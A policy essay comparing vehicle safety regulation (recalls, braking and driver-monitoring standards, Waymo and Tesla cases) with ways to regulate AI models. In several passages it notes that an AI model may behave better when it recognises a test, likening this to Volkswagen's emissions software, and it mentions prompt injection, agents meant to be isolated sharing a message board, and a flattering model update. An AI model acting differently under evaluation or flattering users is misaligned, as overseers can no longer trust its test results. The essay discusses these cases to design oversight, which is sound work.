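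The NTSB is investigating incidents with Austin school buses, including two in January 2026, after the update. In November, NHTSA opened its own inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the violations happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This doesn't show that the fix made things worse, since the period after it was longer and schools were by then watching for violations. But Waymo was wrong about its own fix even though it had all the advantages Tesla lacked, including full control of its cars.

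### Withdrawing a model

The closest equivalent to a recall in AI is withdrawing a version of a model, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to order a withdrawal.

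Withdrawal works best when a new version introduces the fault, because the developer can go back to the old one. It doesn't help with prompt injection, since earlier versions are vulnerable too. For a weakness in every version, the regulator has to restrict what the model can do or require a new safeguard.

Withdrawing a model also affects the people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. A hospital that has tested its software with one version of a model can't safely switch to another immediately. The Commission's power to restrict a model may therefore be more useful than its power to withdraw one. Under a restriction, a developer can switch off a dangerous tool and leave the rest of the service running.

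Checking a fix should be easier for AI models than for cars. A tester can put the old and new versions of a model through the same situations thousands of times. If a fix is meant to reduce failures to one in 10,000, and the trials are independent and realistic, about 30,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that it has. For many tasks, a computer can run that many trials in a day or so, but Waymo can't safely test a robotaxi by sending it past 30,000 real school buses.

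The developer shouldn't be the only one to run these trials, because it may test a fix on cases it already knows, as Anthropic did with its new monitoring tools. A regulator or independent laboratory would need some cases the developer has never seen, and would have to replace them as they become known.

A power to recall hosted models is worth having if the developer has to restrict the faulty feature until someone else has tested the fix, and if the regulator has a deadline for publishing the result. Under those conditions, Waymo would have had to avoid school buses for a while, and Tesla's customers would know by now whether their update works.

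### Standards for brakes and for attention

A recall deals with one product after it has failed, while a performance standard sets requirements in advance for every maker's product. From September 2029, a new US standard, FMVSS 127, will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. In the fastest tests the driver also brakes, though not hard enough, so the requirement is weaker when the driver does nothing, as in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. At speeds up to about 90 mph, the car must still brake when a crash is imminent.

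The standard also tests for false alarms. The car has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking sharply, so a car that brakes for everything would fail. Ford described this trade-off when it defended its 65 mph cut-off, but the standard sets both limits publicly and for every maker.

FMVSS 127 has no results yet, but older crash tests do. IIHS found that drivers of cars with its best side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with its worst. Ratings like these have no legal force, but they influence buyers.

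They also show how carmakers respond to a test. In 2012, IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016, it tried the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did equally well. Carmakers had improved the side that IIHS tested and often left the other side weaker, until IIHS began to rate that side too.

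For driver monitoring, Euro NCAP sets stricter limits than Ford did for the Mach-E.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away from the road | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Several short looks | No limit | Warning after 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |

Ford's system did not count the San Antonio driver's short looks away from the road in the last five seconds before the crash. Under the Euro NCAP rule, they would have added up towards a warning, because none of his glances back at the road was long enough to reset the count.

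Euro NCAP can only deduct points. In countries that apply UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, a carmaker can't sell a Level 2 system unless it checks whether the driver is paying attention. The US doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to help write a performance standard for driver monitoring. In April 2026 the NTSB replaced that request with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require monitoring systems that add up short glances, can tell a phone held in front of the driver from the road, and repeat their alerts quickly enough to limit the time a driver looks away.

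In March 2024, IIHS's first safeguard ratings caught a weakness in Ford's BlueCruise before the NTSB reported on it. BlueCruise will run with automatic emergency braking switched off, which loses a system credit in the ratings. It was one of 11 systems, out of 14, rated "poor" overall, despite its strong driver monitoring. Two years later the NTSB still had to ask Ford to stop new cars from running BlueCruise with the braking off, so a bad rating isn't always enough to make a carmaker fix a problem.

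### A standard for user oversight

Rules about where drivers look can't ensure that they respond to what they see. On Volvo's test track, drivers who were looking at the obstacle still hit it. A rule that made AI users keep a permission prompt open for five seconds would have the same fault, because it would measure how long the prompt was on the screen and not whether anyone understood it.

A tester can measure oversight directly by giving ordinary users real work, planting a dangerous command or a false citation in it, and counting how many people catch it. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts shows that a company can do this. A regulator would also need to count how often users reject something harmless, because a user who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but get no work done. FMVSS 127 includes false-alarm tests for the same reason.

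The test conditions matter as much as the score. Testers should have the same skills as the product's customers, shouldn't know about the planted error, and should encounter it after at least an hour of routine approvals. One error per tester is enough. With 300 testers, if 80% catch the error, the margin of error is about ±4.5 percentage points. At $100 per tester, the test would cost $30,000, a small expense for a large developer.

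A standard that set only a minimum catch rate for users could keep developers relying on user approval even where an automatic classifier stops more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past the users, 116 got past the automatic classifier, and 110 would have got past both. A better standard would limit the total number of dangerous actions that get through and let the developer choose how to stop them. A company that claims "a human approves every action" should also have to publish how many planted errors those humans catch.

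This would work for agents and for tools with a narrow purpose, such as legal research. It would work less well for a general chatbot, because nobody can plant a representative error in every kind of conversation. Independent raters could still start with common and dangerous kinds, such as questions about medicines, without a new law. They should change the questions often, since developers will train for whatever the raters measure, much as carmakers strengthened the driver's side when raters tested it.

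### Blocking a use or forbidding it

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. By October 2021, five had replied to say what they were doing, but Tesla had not. In its 2023 recall filing, Tesla still described Autosteer as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways". The recall increased monitoring of drivers who used it elsewhere but did not block them from doing so.

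A limit on use is only useful if it matches what the system can do. Ford's software blocked hands-free driving outside mapped highways, but both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on those highways. The system could handle that kind of road, but Ford permitted speeds too high for the cruise control to deal with a stopped car. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise without active speed assistance, and has since asked Ford for speed settings that take account of traffic and the complexity of the road.

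Waymo provides better examples. In spring 2026 it found that its cars might slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. It had no permanent fix, so it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. All the affected cars had these restrictions by 20 April, eleven days before Waymo filed the recall report, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In June it restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones and keep going at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Both restrictions cost Waymo business, but neither depended on a fix that might not work, whereas near school buses Waymo relied on the fix alone.

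AI companies mostly restrict use by writing rules. OpenAI's policy forbids tailored legal advice without a lawyer's involvement, but the model will usually give some. The company could try to block such requests with a filter, but filters have the same problem as a radar that detects a thousand signs for every stopped car. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the rule, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it would block 95 forbidden ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, a ratio of about 1 to 105. Much of the harm would fall on people with no other source of advice.

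Limits on what an agent can do avoid most of this trouble. An agent without access to a payment tool can't make a payment, whatever instructions a web page contains, so the developer doesn't have to guess the user's purpose or recognise the attack. If the user needs the agent to make payments, the software can restrict the amount and the recipients. These limits resemble BlueCruise's map. A business can set them even when it runs a published model on its own computers.

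Anthropic applied this idea to itself in October 2026, when it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. A model without internet access can't work around a website's restrictions. Customers' agents usually need the internet to be useful, so they need narrower limits.

Technical isolation can also fail. During the Hugging Face incident, 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate shared a message board. Someone therefore has to test the isolation by trying to get through it, as IIHS covered a car's camera to see whether the system detected the obstruction.

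Of the four remedies, limits on actions suit agents best, and developers could adopt them without waiting for a regulator. An agent could start with permission to read but not to send, pay or delete, and the user could add each permission when a task needs it. Users may grant every permission at once to avoid being asked again, as many Claude Code users did with standing approvals. Permission for actions that can do irreversible harm should therefore expire when the task ends.

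### Approval before release

In the US, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA began examining the technical data behind Tesla's certification the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will look at how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to a car without those controls. None of the federal standards tests whether software can drive safely, so even a valid certification wouldn't show that the Cybercab drives safely, which matters most to a passenger.

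In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before its maker can sell it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also requires approval for self-driving features, and sets the goal that these cars be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". UN negotiators have written a global regulation for automated driving that combines tests with an audit of the company, monitoring after release, and a safety case.

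A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an agent that handles email, the main claim might be that an attacker can't use it to steal private files. The developer could argue that planted text rarely misleads the model, that a classifier stops most of the remaining attempts, and that the user has to approve any message to a new address.

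This format helps a reviewer find weaknesses. A developer might multiply the miss rates of the classifier and the user, which assumes that they fail independently. Anthropic's figures let a reviewer check that assumption. The classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers approved 86.4%, so if their failures were independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. In fact 110 did, because the testers did worse on the commands that had fooled the classifier. The error is small here, but it could be large against an attacker who designs a command to look routine to both.

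In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make in a safety case: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Anthropic's risk reports make similar arguments. METR accepted the reports' conclusion in 2026, mainly because of what the models couldn't yet do, and arguments from inability are the easiest of the four kinds to test.

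US practice in AI is looser than self-certification, in which a carmaker certifies its cars against standards that the government wrote. California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, so the developer both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice send the Commission a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they release it, but they don't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

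A regulator couldn't approve every use of a general-purpose model, because nobody can list the uses. It could require approval for models that pose a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and for products that act without supervision in areas like medicine or payments. Developers who publish a model's weights should need approval before release, since no later remedy can reach copies people have already downloaded.

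### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Testing usually costs little compared with the product. NHTSA estimated that FMVSS 127 would cost about $23 a car. A carmakers' trade group raised a more serious objection when it sued to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology could not meet it. A standard should be strict enough to change products, but at least some makers should be able to meet it by the deadline. For AI, the cost would be hardest on small companies, so a law could require the developer of the underlying model to pay for the main tests and a small business to test only what it has added.

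Delay is a stronger reason for caution. In November 2021 Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to require technology in new cars that detects drunk drivers. The department missed the deadline. According to the NTSB, NHTSA received more than 18,000 comments on its first proposal, expected to finish analysing them in November 2026, and had no date for a rule. The braking standard will take full effect 13 years after the Williston crash, and an AI rule that took as long would be based on models that nobody uses any more.

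Writing a standard and reviewing a product take different amounts of time. A review that always takes 30 days delays each model by 30 days, but the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next if the regulator has enough staff to review several at once. For a model that helps doctors, even a month's delay could lead to deaths. Releasing the model to a limited group during the review would reduce that harm. Urgent security fixes should go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards. To keep the standards current, a law could set the goal and leave the tests to an expert body that revises them every year, as Euro NCAP and IIHS revise theirs without waiting for legislatures.

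The worst outcome would be a safety case that people sign without questioning. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the document had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger that caused the fire. NASA's engineers had taken similar reassurance from each shuttle that returned with damaged O-rings.

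Tests can mislead regulators, as documents can. Regulators approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running, and Volkswagen sold millions of them. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model may learn to behave better when it recognises a test, even if nobody programs it to, so regulators should compare a model's test results with logs of its ordinary use.

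A reviewer who is paid to find faults and can refuse approval is the best protection against box-ticking. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", an error that a reviewer who only checked for the right headings would have missed. But METR could only publish its criticism, while a regulator could have told the company to answer it before releasing the model.
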